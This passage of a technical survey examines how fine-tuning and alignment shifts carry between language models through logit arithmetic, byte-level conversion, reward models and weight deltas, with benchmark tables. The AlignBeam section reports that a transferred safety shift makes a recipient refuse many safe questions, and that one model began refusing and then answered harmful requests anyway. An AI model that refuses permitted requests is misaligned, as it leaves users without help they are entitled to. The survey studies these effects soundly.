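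The code results are the weakest. The expert was Code Llama 7B Python, which Meta made by further pretraining on code, so this experiment doesn't transfer alignment tuning. In three of the four comparisons, the larger recipient with the shift did worse than the small expert alone. On DS-1000, for example, the 70B recipient reached 50.6% and the 7B expert 53.6%. Liu and colleagues explain this by regrouping the formula as the expert's logits plus the difference between the large and small base models' logits. They suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised. But a directly tuned 70B model reaches 67.6%, so the extra scale clearly can help with code, even though adding logits doesn't produce that benefit.

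Raising $\alpha$ can improve one quality while reducing another. When Liu and colleagues raised $\alpha$ on TruthfulQA, truthfulness kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger tuning makes a model decline more questions. *ProxyThinker* (2025) used the same formula for reasoning about images. It outperformed the untuned recipient with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1.0, but as $\alpha$ neared 1.5, its results approached those of the small expert and the advantage of a large recipient disappeared.

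### Which tokens move

Liu and colleagues also looked at where the chat shift changed the 13B model's probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most tended to appear in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In arithmetic solutions, the shift raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct. They take this to suggest that instruction tuning mainly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge.

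Reinforcement learning on mathematics also seems to change only a few token choices. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that more than 95% of the tokens in solutions written by a tuned 32B Qwen2.5 model were also the untuned model's first choice. Many of the differences came where the tuned model started to check its work or try another approach. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on identical text and found the largest differences at the start of the response. If the important changes are concentrated in a few places, a small donor model has fewer shifts to get right, but an error in one of them could send the whole response in the wrong direction.

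### Later results on skills and preferences

Ouyang and colleagues applied the proxy-tuning formula with donors trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, without supervised tuning first. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the shift from a 14B Qwen2.5 donor closed 85% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 32B models. The 32B model's score rose from 68.6% to 80.7% on MATH500, which has competition-style problems, compared with 81.3% for direct tuning. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it rose from 3.3% to 18.3%, compared with 27.6%. This is much better than the Llama 2 arithmetic result and shows that a shift can carry improvements in skill. It is less clear how general the result is. With Llama 3.1, the shift from an 8B donor raised the 70B model's score from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, the arithmetic problems Liu and colleagues used, but only from 5.9% to 7.1% on olympiad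 problems. There was no directly tuned 70B model for comparison.

The shift works better when the donor and recipient are closer in size. The same 7B Qwen2.5 donor closed 84% of the gap for the 14B model and 63% for the 32B model. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found larger improvements in alignment when the two models were closer in size. Adapting the strength of the shift during generation might help. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) did this and closed 72% of the gap for a 13B model with 1.1B donors and 91% with 7B donors. It mostly used supervised tuning on particular tasks.

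Adding the shift reproduces direct tuning exactly only if the recipient's own shift is a multiple of the donor's, as *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) states for the same formula. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, measured how close two models come to this. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B separately by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then compared their shifts on the same tokens in 2,048 responses. The median correlation was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement up to scale, but it fell to 0.32 using only the ranking of tokens by shift. This gap suggests that the models agree mostly on the tokens with large shifts and much less on the rest. These models should be a favourable case, because they come from one series and had the same kind of training.

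Some recent methods use the shift to train the recipient, which avoids running three models every time someone asks a question. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, provide the clearest test of preference tuning on its own. They applied DPO to Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, a model that had already learnt to follow instructions, and took the difference that DPO alone had made. They then trained Qwen2 7B Instruct so that its own change would match this shift:

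$$\gamma\,\log\frac{\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\approx\log\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, adding the shift raised the 7B model's win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, although DPO had raised the donor's only from 2.4% to 4.0%. Applying DPO directly to the 7B model gave 39.3%, no improvement over the original model, so the method's advantage over direct DPO may partly reflect a poor DPO run. The method can also amplify the shift. With $\gamma=0.1$, the value used in a separate dialogue experiment, the recipient's target change is ten times the donor's.

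When Zhu and colleagues added the entire logit difference between the 1.5B base model and its instruction-tuned version to the 7B base model, the 7B model improved only from 7.7% to 9.3%. They attribute the small gain to missing knowledge that supervised tuning normally adds. The result suggests that preferences may transfer well to a model that already follows instructions, while the full base-to-chat shift can fall far short on difficult requests.

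Feng and colleagues show that a donor's shift can improve a recipient that already outperforms the donor. Their 1.5B donor scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, while their 7B recipient started at 56.7%. Training the recipient to imitate the donor lowered its score to about 50%, but training it on the donor's shift raised it to 63.1%. But the shift became less reliable in long responses. Training a 1.7B recipient on the first 6,000 tokens of each response gave worse results than stopping at 2,000, possibly because the small models' log-ratios are noisy on text unlike their own.

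In Fu and colleagues' test of instruction following, a shift from Qwen3 4B raised Qwen3 8B's score from 30.6% to 56.3%. A shift from the 1.7B model raised it to 45.1%, slightly below the 47.7% from imitating that model's outputs directly. They also used a shift from the older Qwen2.5 7B to train Qwen3 8B in mathematics, which raised its average score on four contests from 17.3% to 52.5%. Direct reinforcement learning reached 44.5%, but the donor model had been trained more extensively, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

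### Training a reward for reuse

All these methods extract the reward from a donor that somebody tuned for ordinary use. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, train a separate reward model from the start, with reuse in mind. The base model stays frozen. For each training example, the software adds the reward model's output for every token to the base model's log-probabilities and applies softmax:

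$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\theta(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r_\theta(x,y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the next token and $\theta$ is the set of reward model weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ with the usual next-token loss, so it doesn't need comparisons between responses. This raises the reward of the correct token relative to the tokens the base model would typically produce. A new base model can be substituted into the formula with the reward model unchanged. Generation requires one extra model, whereas emulated fine-tuning requires two.

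The two base models must have the same vocabulary, because the reward model produces one number for each vocabulary entry. Chijiwa and colleagues also prove that if the old and new base models give similar probabilities, the two tuned versions will too, as long as no reward is extremely large compared with the average. The bound gets looser as the base models diverge, so it is reassuring for a minor update to a model but offers little assurance when the new base model is very different.

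The experiments used supervised instruction tuning on the Tulu v2 dataset and transferred rewards between Llama models, between Falcon models, and from Qwen2 0.5B to several sizes of Qwen2.5. The method did about as well as emulated fine-tuning on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. So transfer with the explicit reward takes less compute, but it isn't clearly more complete. This may be because the reward model still learns to correct one particular base model, and some of those corrections may not suit another.

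Chijiwa and colleagues also tried adding a training penalty that pushed the rewards for different tokens closer together. This made the reward model less accurate on its own, but combining it with a base model worked no worse than before and sometimes better. A reward can therefore help another model even when it is not good enough to solve the task alone. *GenARM* (2024) applies a similar approach to preference tuning, training a model on human preference data to give a reward for each next token.

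### Style, skill and model family

Tone, format and refusal seem to transfer more reliably than skill, but the contrast is less sharp than the Llama 2 results suggested. A donor trained by reinforcement learning can pass on much of its improvement in mathematics to a recipient of similar size that is already fairly good at it. The evidence on refusal is also narrow, because ToxiGen measures whether a model continues a list of hateful statements, and a model could do well on it without having learnt which requests to refuse in general.

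These experiments provide much less evidence about transfer between families. Donor and recipient were usually pretrained separately, but they mostly came from one developer's series and probably had similar training data. Feng and colleagues describe their recipients as two families, R1-Distill and Qwen3, but the R1-Distill models are derived from Qwen. Zhu and colleagues say they did not explore transfer between architectures.

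Liu and colleagues tried one recipient from another developer, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They trained Llama 2 7B on recent news articles and used the resulting logit shift to adjust GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions about the news, which improved accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. OpenAI's service revealed only the five most likely tokens, so they applied the shift to just the four answer letters. The shift also came from training on news, not alignment. A proper test between families would apply a full alignment shift to another developer's base model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) does this from OLMo 2 to Llama 3.1, after converting both models' predictions from tokens to bytes.

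## Carrying logit shifts between models with different tokenizers

Two models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, which rules out adding one model's logit shift directly to the other's logits. Researchers have tried to translate the shift, either by pairing tokens with similar spellings or by converting both models to a smaller unit of text. They have also used small aligned models to choose among the recipient's drafts or to write parts of its responses. Only some of these methods transfer the difference between a tuned model and its base, while the others use an aligned model's own predictions, which reflect its pretraining as well as its tuning.

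### One word, two tokenizations

In an invented example, a user asks "Can I open my neighbour's post?" and the response so far is "That is". The donor has a single token for "illegal". The recipient has to write it as "ill" and then "egal". Both models have a token for "ill", which could also begin "ill-advised", and one for "fine". Tuning changed the donor's probabilities as follows:

| | illegal | ill | fine |
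|---|---|---|---|
| **Donor before tuning** | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| **Donor after tuning** | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| **Shift in log-probability** | +1.25 | −0.69 | −1.10 |

Suppose the untuned recipient gives words the same probabilities as the untuned donor. It gives "ill" a probability of 40% and "fine" 60%, and it follows "ill" with "egal" half the time, so it produces "illegal" 20% of the time. A perfect transfer would raise the probability of "illegal" to 70%.

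The +1.25 belongs to a token that the recipient doesn't have, and the recipient's "ill" is a poor substitute because it covers both "illegal" and "ill-advised". Once the recipient has written "ill", the donor also has to score what comes next. Its tokenizer always turns "illegal" into one token, so "egal" almost never followed "ill" in its training data, and its scores for "egal" mean very little. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives an example of this problem in OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. After "Hello wor", the model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives "world" a probability of 0.03, which is sixty times higher even though the model has less text to go on.

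*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* proposes giving the recipient the donor's tokenizer, which would avoid these problems but alter the recipient. The methods below leave both models unchanged.

### Matching tokens by spelling

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-model Control*, trained a separate "delta model" with 110 million parameters to produce the shift. During training they attached it to a frozen Llama 2 7B, which they call the template, and added the two models' outputs together. The data were 52,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4, so this was supervised tuning only. To use the delta model with another recipient, they compute

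$$z_{\text{new}}=\log\operatorname{softmax}(z_{\text{recipient}})+\alpha\,M(z_{\Delta})$$

where $z_\Delta$ is the delta model's output, $\alpha$ is the strength and $M$ rearranges the delta model's scores to fit the recipient's vocabulary.

To build $M$, the software looks for a delta-model token to pair with each of the recipient's tokens. It considers only pairs in which one token is a prefix of the other, and picks the pair with the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest letters to insert, delete or change. For "ultimate", the candidates might be "ultimately", "ult" and "u", and it picks "ultimately". Earlier methods used edit distance without the prefix rule and could pair "ultimate" with "estimate".

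In the example, the recipient's "ill" has an exact counterpart in the donor, so it receives that token's shift of −0.69, and "fine" receives −1.10. The probability of "ill" rises from 40% to 50% only because "fine" fell further. The +1.25 for "illegal" never reaches the recipient. If the shift also doesn't help at the next step, "illegal" ends up at 25% instead of 70%. The problem affects only words that the two tokenizers split differently, so it should be small when the vocabularies share most common words.

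The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended instructions, and the gap closed, which is calculated from those win rates. Direct tuning here means LoRA on the same data.

| Recipient | Vocabulary | Untuned | With delta model | Tuned directly | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** (the template) | Same | 4.2% | 30.4% | 68.2% | 41% |
| **Llama 2 13B** | Same | 5.3% | 39.0% | 75.2% | 48% |
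| **Llama 2 70B** | Same | 11.6% | 49.8% | Not available | Not available |
| **Mistral 7B** | Different | 6.8% | 33.3% | 79.9% | 36% |

The 41% was measured on the model that the delta model trained alongside, so it indicates how much of direct tuning a 110-million-parameter add-on can reproduce without any transfer. The 36% on Mistral is only modestly lower, so most of the shortfall from direct tuning probably comes from the limits of the delta model rather than the change of vocabulary. But Mistral is the only recipient with a different vocabulary, and it also differs from Llama 2 in developer and training data.

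The matching details had a fairly small effect. Without the prefix rule, Mistral's win rate fell from 33.3% to 30.2%, which still closes 32% of the gap. A delta model with only 15 million parameters did almost as well as the full one on the first 50 instructions (for Mistral, 52% against 54%). A model that small can't store much knowledge about the world, so it presumably contributes a way of answering.

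Wu and colleagues also checked whether tuning shifts different models in similar ways. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B separately and compared the shifts using Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how far one set of values would have to move to turn into another. The distance between the Mistral and Llama 2 7B shifts was 1.05 when both models had trained on the instruction data, and 4.76 when Llama 2 7B had trained on arithmetic problems instead. The corresponding figures for the two Llama models were 0.66 and 3.52. So the tuning data made a bigger difference than the model or its vocabulary, although this difference was easy to detect because arithmetic solutions look so unlike ordinary responses.

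The other experiment tested unlearning, which removes specific information from a model. Several chat models were first taught facts about fictitious authors, and a delta model was then trained on Llama 2 7B to suppress some of those facts. Adding the resulting shift to Mistral reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 1.00 to 0.00 for the authors to forget, and left it at 0.99 for the authors to keep. Unlearning isn't alignment tuning, but the result shows that a shift can carry something more specific than style across vocabularies. The shift also worsened answers about real authors, where the overlap fell from 0.84 to 0.73, compared with 0.79 after direct tuning.

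Token matching did much worse between Llama 2 and Llama 3. In *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained similar add-on models with 1.1 billion parameters, again by supervised tuning. They matched tokens by edit distance and converted the recipient's scores into the add-on's vocabulary, so the combined system wrote Llama 2 tokens. Only one version of the add-on, which had trained with three sizes of Llama 2 in turn, produced acceptable text with Llama 3 8B. It could only manage basic conversation and did worse than add-ons that shared Llama 3's vocabulary. Lu and colleagues partly blame split words, because when one Llama 3 token becomes several Llama 2 tokens, Llama 3 has to continue from a sequence that it rarely saw in training. Mistral 7B may have been an easier recipient because its vocabulary is the same size as Llama 2's, while Llama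 3's is about four times as large.

### Converting both models to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, each with 256 possible values. If both models predicted the next byte instead of the next token, they would have the same small vocabulary, and the proxy-tuning formula would work unchanged. ByteSampler, the method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, converts most current open-weight models to predict bytes without further training.

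Given the text so far, $s$, ByteSampler lists the token sequences that spell out $s$ and whose last token runs past its end. It leaves out any sequence that the model's own tokenizer would never produce, such as "ill" followed by "egal" in the donor. Then it groups the remaining sequences by the byte that comes directly after $s$ and adds up their probabilities:

$$P(b\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{T\in C_b(s)}P(T)}{\sum_{T\in C(s)}P(T)}$$

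Here $C(s)$ is the list of sequences, $C_b(s)$ is the part of that list that continues with byte $b$, and $P(T)$ is the model's probability for the token sequence $T$. The list stays short because only the last few bytes of a text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

This solves the problem with "illegal". Leaving aside the space before each word, the next byte after "That is" must be "i" or "f". Both "illegal" and "ill" begin with "i", so tuning doubled the donor's probability for "i", from 40% to 80%, and cut that for "f" to a third, from 60% to 20%. Multiplying the recipient's own 40% and 60% by these ratios raises its probability for "i" to 80%. Once the text reads "That is ill", ByteSampler still includes "illegal" among the tokens the donor may be partway through. Tuning raised the donor's probability that "e" comes next from 50% to 87.5%, and the recipient's rises by the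 same amount. The recipient therefore writes "illegal" in 80% × 87.5% = 70% of cases, as it should.

The conversion loses very little accuracy. On English text, OLMo 2 1B had a prediction error of 0.87 bits per character after conversion and 0.85 before. Cutting the text off at an arbitrary character and tokenizing what was left, with no correction, gave an error of 6.94. The main drawback is speed, because the models have to predict every byte instead of every token, and an English token is about 4.5 characters long.

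ByteSampler applied OLMo 2's tuning to the Llama 3.1 8B base model, using OLMo 2 1B Instruct as the expert and OLMo 2 1B as the anti-expert. The expert was trained with supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so the shift includes the effects of all three.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaEval 2** (open-ended instructions) | 0.88% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
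| **GSM8K** (arithmetic word problems) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| **MMLU** (multiple-choice exam questions) | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

There is no directly tuned Llama among these results, so one can't calculate the gap closed.

The GSM8K result is the most informative. The prompts included five worked examples, so the untuned model already had a format to copy, and the shift still added 21 points. The recipient also finished 25 points above the expert, so it wasn't merely imitating the expert. The MMLU gain is harder to interpret. That test asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples, and the untuned model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the improvement may come from answering in the right format. On AlpacaEval 2, the recipient only matched an expert one-eighth its size, perhaps because the shift transferred the expert's weaknesses along with its style.

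The two models in this experiment differed in developer, pretraining run, architecture and tokenizer, and the shift was still very useful. That is strong evidence against extending the shared-origin view to outputs, though it comes from a single pair of models. Llama 3's tokenizer appears to extend an older OpenAI tokenizer, which is also the source of OLMo 2's vocabulary. ByteSampler doesn't depend on this overlap, but a pair with less in common would be a harder test of tokenization and more convincing.

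### Scoring text the recipient has already written

A donor pair, consisting of a tuned model and its base, can score any text after splitting it into the pair's own tokens. The score is the pair's implicit reward, the log-ratio of the probabilities that the tuned model and the base assign to the text. *Weak-to-Strong Search* uses this score to avoid combining vocabularies. The recipient model generates several short continuations, the donor pair scores each one, and the search keeps the best and repeats from there.

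In the example, the donor pair tokenizes "illegal" as one token and scores "That is illegal" at +1.25 and "That is fine" at −1.10. If the recipient generates four continuations, there is a 59% chance that at least one contains "illegal", and the search will keep it. With 16 continuations the chance is 97%, well above the 70% that tuning produced in the donor. The strength of the effect therefore depends on the number of continuations as well as on the shift, and generating more of them can make the effect stronger than it was in the donor.

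This method provides the best evidence on carrying preference tuning across vocabularies. One donor pair was Zephyr 7B and the supervised model it was trained from, which differ only by DPO. With this pair's guidance, Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the donors' own win rates were only about 10%. The win rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from which the researchers could only sample text, rose from 16.0% to 20.1%. A search that ranked drafts by the recipient's own probabilities instead of the donors' scores brought no obvious improvement, so the donors' scores seem to matter.

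The gains are small, and the recipients had already been alignment-tuned. The researchers couldn't reproduce the donors' training, so they didn't tune the recipients directly for comparison. They could make that comparison in a more artificial setting, where a known reward model generated the preference data. There, a GPT-2 pair with 124 million parameters guided larger base models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, in summarizing Reddit posts, and the results nearly matched direct tuning. However, the method can't produce text that the recipient would never write, because the donor pair can only choose among the recipient's outputs.

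### Mixing in an aligned model's predictions

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) wanted to restore refusals in models that had lost them through specialist training. Their method, AlignBeam, takes the 50 likeliest next tokens from a small aligned model, turns each one into text and splits that text with the recipient's tokenizer. If the result is a single recipient token $d$, its new score is

$$f(d)=\alpha\,P_{\text{aligned}}(d)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{recipient}}(d)$$

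with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.5. The software then rescales the scores to add up to 1. By default it drops any token that splits into several pieces, which happens to about 12% of the aligned model's tokens when the two models come from different families.

In the example, "illegal" is one of those tokens. It splits into "ill" and "egal", so AlignBeam drops it, even though the tuned donor gave it 70%. The score for "ill" is the average of the donor's 10% and the recipient's 40%, or 25%, and the score for "fine" is 40%. After rescaling, "ill" has 38%, slightly less than the recipient alone gave it. A variant that adds the dropped token's probability to its first piece would raise "ill" to 60% or more. The default still works well for refusals, probably because stock openings such as "I'm sorry" consist of common tokens that most vocabularies contain.

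AlignBeam mixes only the first few tokens of a response, usually six, on the theory that refusal depends mostly on how a response begins. It prepares three openings this way. The recipient model then completes each opening on its own, and a small judge model selects the safest response.

Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5 3B Instruct as the aligned model for five recipient models. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. One recipient, Qwen3 8B Base, shares the aligned model's vocabulary and already refused 91.9% of the requests. For the other four (Llama 3.1 8B, medical and financial models built on Llama 3, and a mathematics model from DeepSeek), the average rose from 24.6% to 90.4%.

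These rates count any response that contains one of 22 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so a model can score well without refusing the request. After six mixed tokens, the DeepSeek model started to refuse, then answered the harmful request. Chawla and colleagues had to mix 20 tokens to suppress this behavior.

A much simpler method, which starts every response with a fixed refusal, does about as well. The table shows refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B. Higher is better in the first four rows. The requests in the last two rows are harmless, so lower is better there.

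| Test | Untuned | Fixed refusal opening | AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AdvBench** | 17.5% | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| **HarmBench**, standard | 15.0% | 82.0% | 79.6% |
| **HarmBench**, contextual | 8.1% | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| **Sorry-Bench** | 10.9% | 63.0% | 61.4% |
| **OR-Bench-Hard** (harmless) | 11.0% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| **JailbreakBench** (harmless) | 10.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% |

The fixed opening uses no second model, so it can't transfer anything from one. If it produces the same refusals as AlignBeam on harmful requests and only slightly more on harmless ones, then most of AlignBeam's effect doesn't require the donor model's ability to tell the two apart.

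Chawla and colleagues also replaced the aligned donor model with its untuned base version. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B still rose by roughly 25 to 52 percentage points, depending on the test, and switching back to the aligned version added about 25 more. Since AlignBeam subtracts no base model, those 25 points are the nearest available estimate of what the donor's tuning contributed. However, Qwen3 8B Base's score of 91.9% suggests that some Qwen base models learn to refuse during pretraining, in which case an untuned Qwen donor is not a neutral baseline.

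The aligned model's excessive caution carried over too. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. On WildJailbreak, where harmful requests are elaborately disguised, the average over the five recipients barely changed, from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the short stretch of mixing, which gives little protection when the harm comes later in the response. The small donor may also fail to recognize the disguised requests as harmful.

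The AlignBeam paper concludes that safety alignment "can be loaned at inference time", which is a fair description. A logit shift cancels out whatever the tuned donor has in common with its base, while AlignBeam's formula includes the donor's entire distribution. The results therefore show that a small aligned model can partly protect a model from another family, but not that the change tuning made to the small model would have the same effect on other models.

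### Borrowing whole words

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses an aligned model to write a few of the words in the recipient's output. The recipient, a base model, generates text by itself until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, typically 0.3 or 0.4. The aligned model then writes one word, up to the next space, and the recipient continues from there. The models exchange only text, so they can use different tokenizers.

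The method can help only where the recipient is uncertain. In the example, the recipient gives "fine" a probability of 60%, which is above the threshold, so it writes "fine" without using the donor. If that probability were below the threshold, the aligned donor would write "illegal" and the recipient would process it as "ill" and "egal", a split familiar from its training.

Fei and colleagues found that uncertainty is usually a good guide to where a chat model's choices differ from its base model's. On arithmetic problems, they looked for places where the first choice of Llama 2 70B's chat version was not among the base model's top three. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of these places while flagging only 11% of all tokens. In the main experiments, the aligned model produced about 10% of the final text, mostly formatting or linking words such as "Great" and "Here".

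The experiments tested donors from two other developers on Gemma 2 27B, a base model from Google. The donors were all chat-tuned, but with different data and methods. The table also includes a small Gemma donor for comparison. The directly tuned recipient is Google's own version of the 27B model, which scores 85.4% on GSM8K and 75.1% on MMLU.

| | GSM8K | Gap closed | MMLU | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
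| **Gemma 2 27B, untuned** | 6.7% | – | 17.7% | – |
| **With words from Llama 2 7B Chat** | 65.3% | 74% | 67.0% | 86% |
| **With words from OLMo 7B Instruct** | 43.3% | 47% | 64.4% | 81% |
| **With words from Gemma 2 2B Instruct** | 74.6% | 86% | 66.8% | 86% |

On MMLU, a donor from another family helped about as much as one from the Gemma family. The choice of donor mattered more on GSM8K. All three combinations beat both their donor and the untuned recipient. One donor, Llama 2 7B Chat, scores only 25.5% on GSM8K by itself, so most of the arithmetic must have come from Gemma.

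The starting scores are misleadingly low, however, because the prompts contained no examples and untuned models often fail to address the question. Fei and colleagues compared their method with using a fixed prompt of three example exchanges and no second model. Over 11 tests, the prompt alone raised Gemma 2 27B's average from 12.4% to 59.8%, while words from the small Gemma donor raised it to 70.3%. The directly tuned model reached 74.4%, so the prompt closed 76% of the gap and the donor's words closed 93%. On open-ended instructions, the prompt did slightly better than the donor's words.

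Passing words between models can also do harm. *To Intervene or Not* (2026), which develops a version of this approach that blends the two models' predictions, found that guidance from an aligned model made results worse than the untuned base model's for some combinations of models and tasks.

These results are useful for getting good answers from a new base model, but they are weaker evidence for a portable delta than proxy-tuning through bytes. The words come from everything the aligned model learnt, including its pretraining, and no base model is subtracted. They also influence the recipient as a prompt would. If a response starts with "Great, let's solve this problem step by step", a base model will tend to continue with a worked solution, because that is what usually follows such a sentence. A closer test of the delta would let the untuned donor write words at the same places and count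 only the tuned donor's additional gain.

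## Weight deltas between models that share a pretrained starting point

Once a weight delta has been added to the recipient model, the recipient runs without the donor. The addition makes sense only if the two models' weights have matching coordinates, which a shared origin should provide. Related models can still differ a lot, because developers continue to train them or replace their tokenizers. Researchers can use those differences to test how closely related two models must be for a delta to transfer.

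### Arithmetic on deltas from one base

Adding a delta at full strength to the base it came from recovers the tuned model by definition. Ilharco and colleagues found that deltas from a common base can also be combined. They added pairs of image-recognition deltas to CLIP, and the resulting models kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately tuned models. When they added all eight of their deltas, the best model kept 91.2%.

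They could even build a delta for a task without labelled examples. To judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews, they started with a delta from labelled Yelp reviews and corrected it for the change of website:

$$\tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}}\approx\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}}+\left(\tau_{\text{Amazon, text}}-\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}}\right)$$

The two deltas in brackets came from ordinary language modelling on the reviews. A T5-base model with this estimate reached 92.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 90.8% for the Yelp-tuned model and 93.2% for direct tuning.

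The common base matters because training fitted all these deltas to the same model's sensitivity to weight changes. Deltas for different tasks were also nearly orthogonal, which helps explain why they interfered so little. These results don't show what happens when the base model changes.

### From one Llama version to another

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested that with Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their hypothesis was that similar tuning changes both versions by about the same amount:

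$$\theta^{3.0}_{\text{tuned}}-\theta^{3.0}_{\text{base}}\approx\theta^{3.1}_{\text{tuned}}-\theta^{3.1}_{\text{base}}$$

If so, adding the left-hand side to the Llama 3.1 base should give something close to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The researchers added it without further training. The gap closed is calculated from the paper's scores.

| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the 3.0 delta | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Gap closed |
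|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IFEval** (explicit instructions) | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 106% |
| **GSM8K** (arithmetic word problems) | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 78% |
| **MATH** (competition problems) | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% | 34% |
| **ARC-Challenge** (science questions) | 79.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 80% |
| **GPQA** (harder science questions) | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.3% | 114% |
| **MMLU** (exam questions) | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% | −28% |

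The poor results on MATH and MMLU probably reflect the donor's tuning rather than a failed transfer. Llama 3.0 Instruct scores only 28.8% on MATH and 64.9% on MMLU, and the recipient did about as well on both. The reverse transfer supports this explanation, since Llama 3.1's delta raised the Llama 3.0 base from 17.3% to 44.7% on MATH, far above Llama 3.0 Instruct. The two base models score within two points of each other on all six tests, so most of the difference between the Instruct models must come from how Meta tuned them. The reverse transfer did fall short on GPQA, where the 3.1 delta brought Llama 3.0 to only 25.9%, while both Instruct models score about 31%.

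It is not entirely clear how closely Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 are related. Lin and colleagues describe them as trained on "the same or similar data", which doesn't establish that Meta made Llama 3.1 by continuing from Llama 3.0's weights. The successful transfer suggests a shared origin, since adding a delta to unrelated weights should do little better than adding noise. But that inference assumes that transfer depends on a shared origin, so the Llama result can't also be used to test that assumption.

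Lin and colleagues also moved deltas from the Tülu 3 models, which other researchers tuned from the Llama 3.1 base in three stages: supervised tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage has its own checkpoint, so its contribution can be calculated separately. The table gives the change in percentage points when Llama 3.1 went through each stage and when Llama 3.0 received the corresponding part of the delta.

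| Stage | GSM8K, trained | GSM8K, transferred | MATH, trained | MATH, transferred | IFEval, trained | IFEval, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised tuning** | +19.6 | +16.2 | +12.3 | +9.0 | +35.6 | +34.6 |
| **DPO** | +7.9 | +9.3 | +10.8 | +11.8 | +9.7 | +13.8 |
| **Reinforcement learning** | +3.8 | +4.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

This is a fairly clean test of preference tuning, and the DPO stage improved the recipient at least as much as it had improved the donor. The main limitation is that these tests measure mathematics and instruction-following, but not refusals or honesty.

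### How close the two models must be

The OLMo 2 7B model allows a more controlled test because its developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Lin and colleagues took three checkpoints from the first stage, which used general web text, and two from a shorter second stage with more scientific and mathematical material. They tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting delta to the other four checkpoints. This was supervised tuning for one skill, so it doesn't test alignment tuning. The columns show the recipients' accuracy on GSM8K.

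| | Stage 1, 300K steps | Stage 1, 600K steps | Stage 1, 929K steps | Stage 2, 6K steps | Stage 2, 12K steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untuned** | 13.2% | 19.4% | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| **Delta from stage 1, 300K** | – | 26.6% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| **Delta from stage 1, 600K** | 19.0% | – | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| **Delta from stage 1, 929K** | 14.3% | 25.0% | – | 68.6% | 70.3% |
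| **Delta from stage 2, 6K** | 11.8% | 18.0% | 22.6% | – | 77.1% |
| **Delta from stage 2, 12K** | 11.9% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 72.9% | – |
| **Tuned directly** | 45.1% | 50.7% | 60.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

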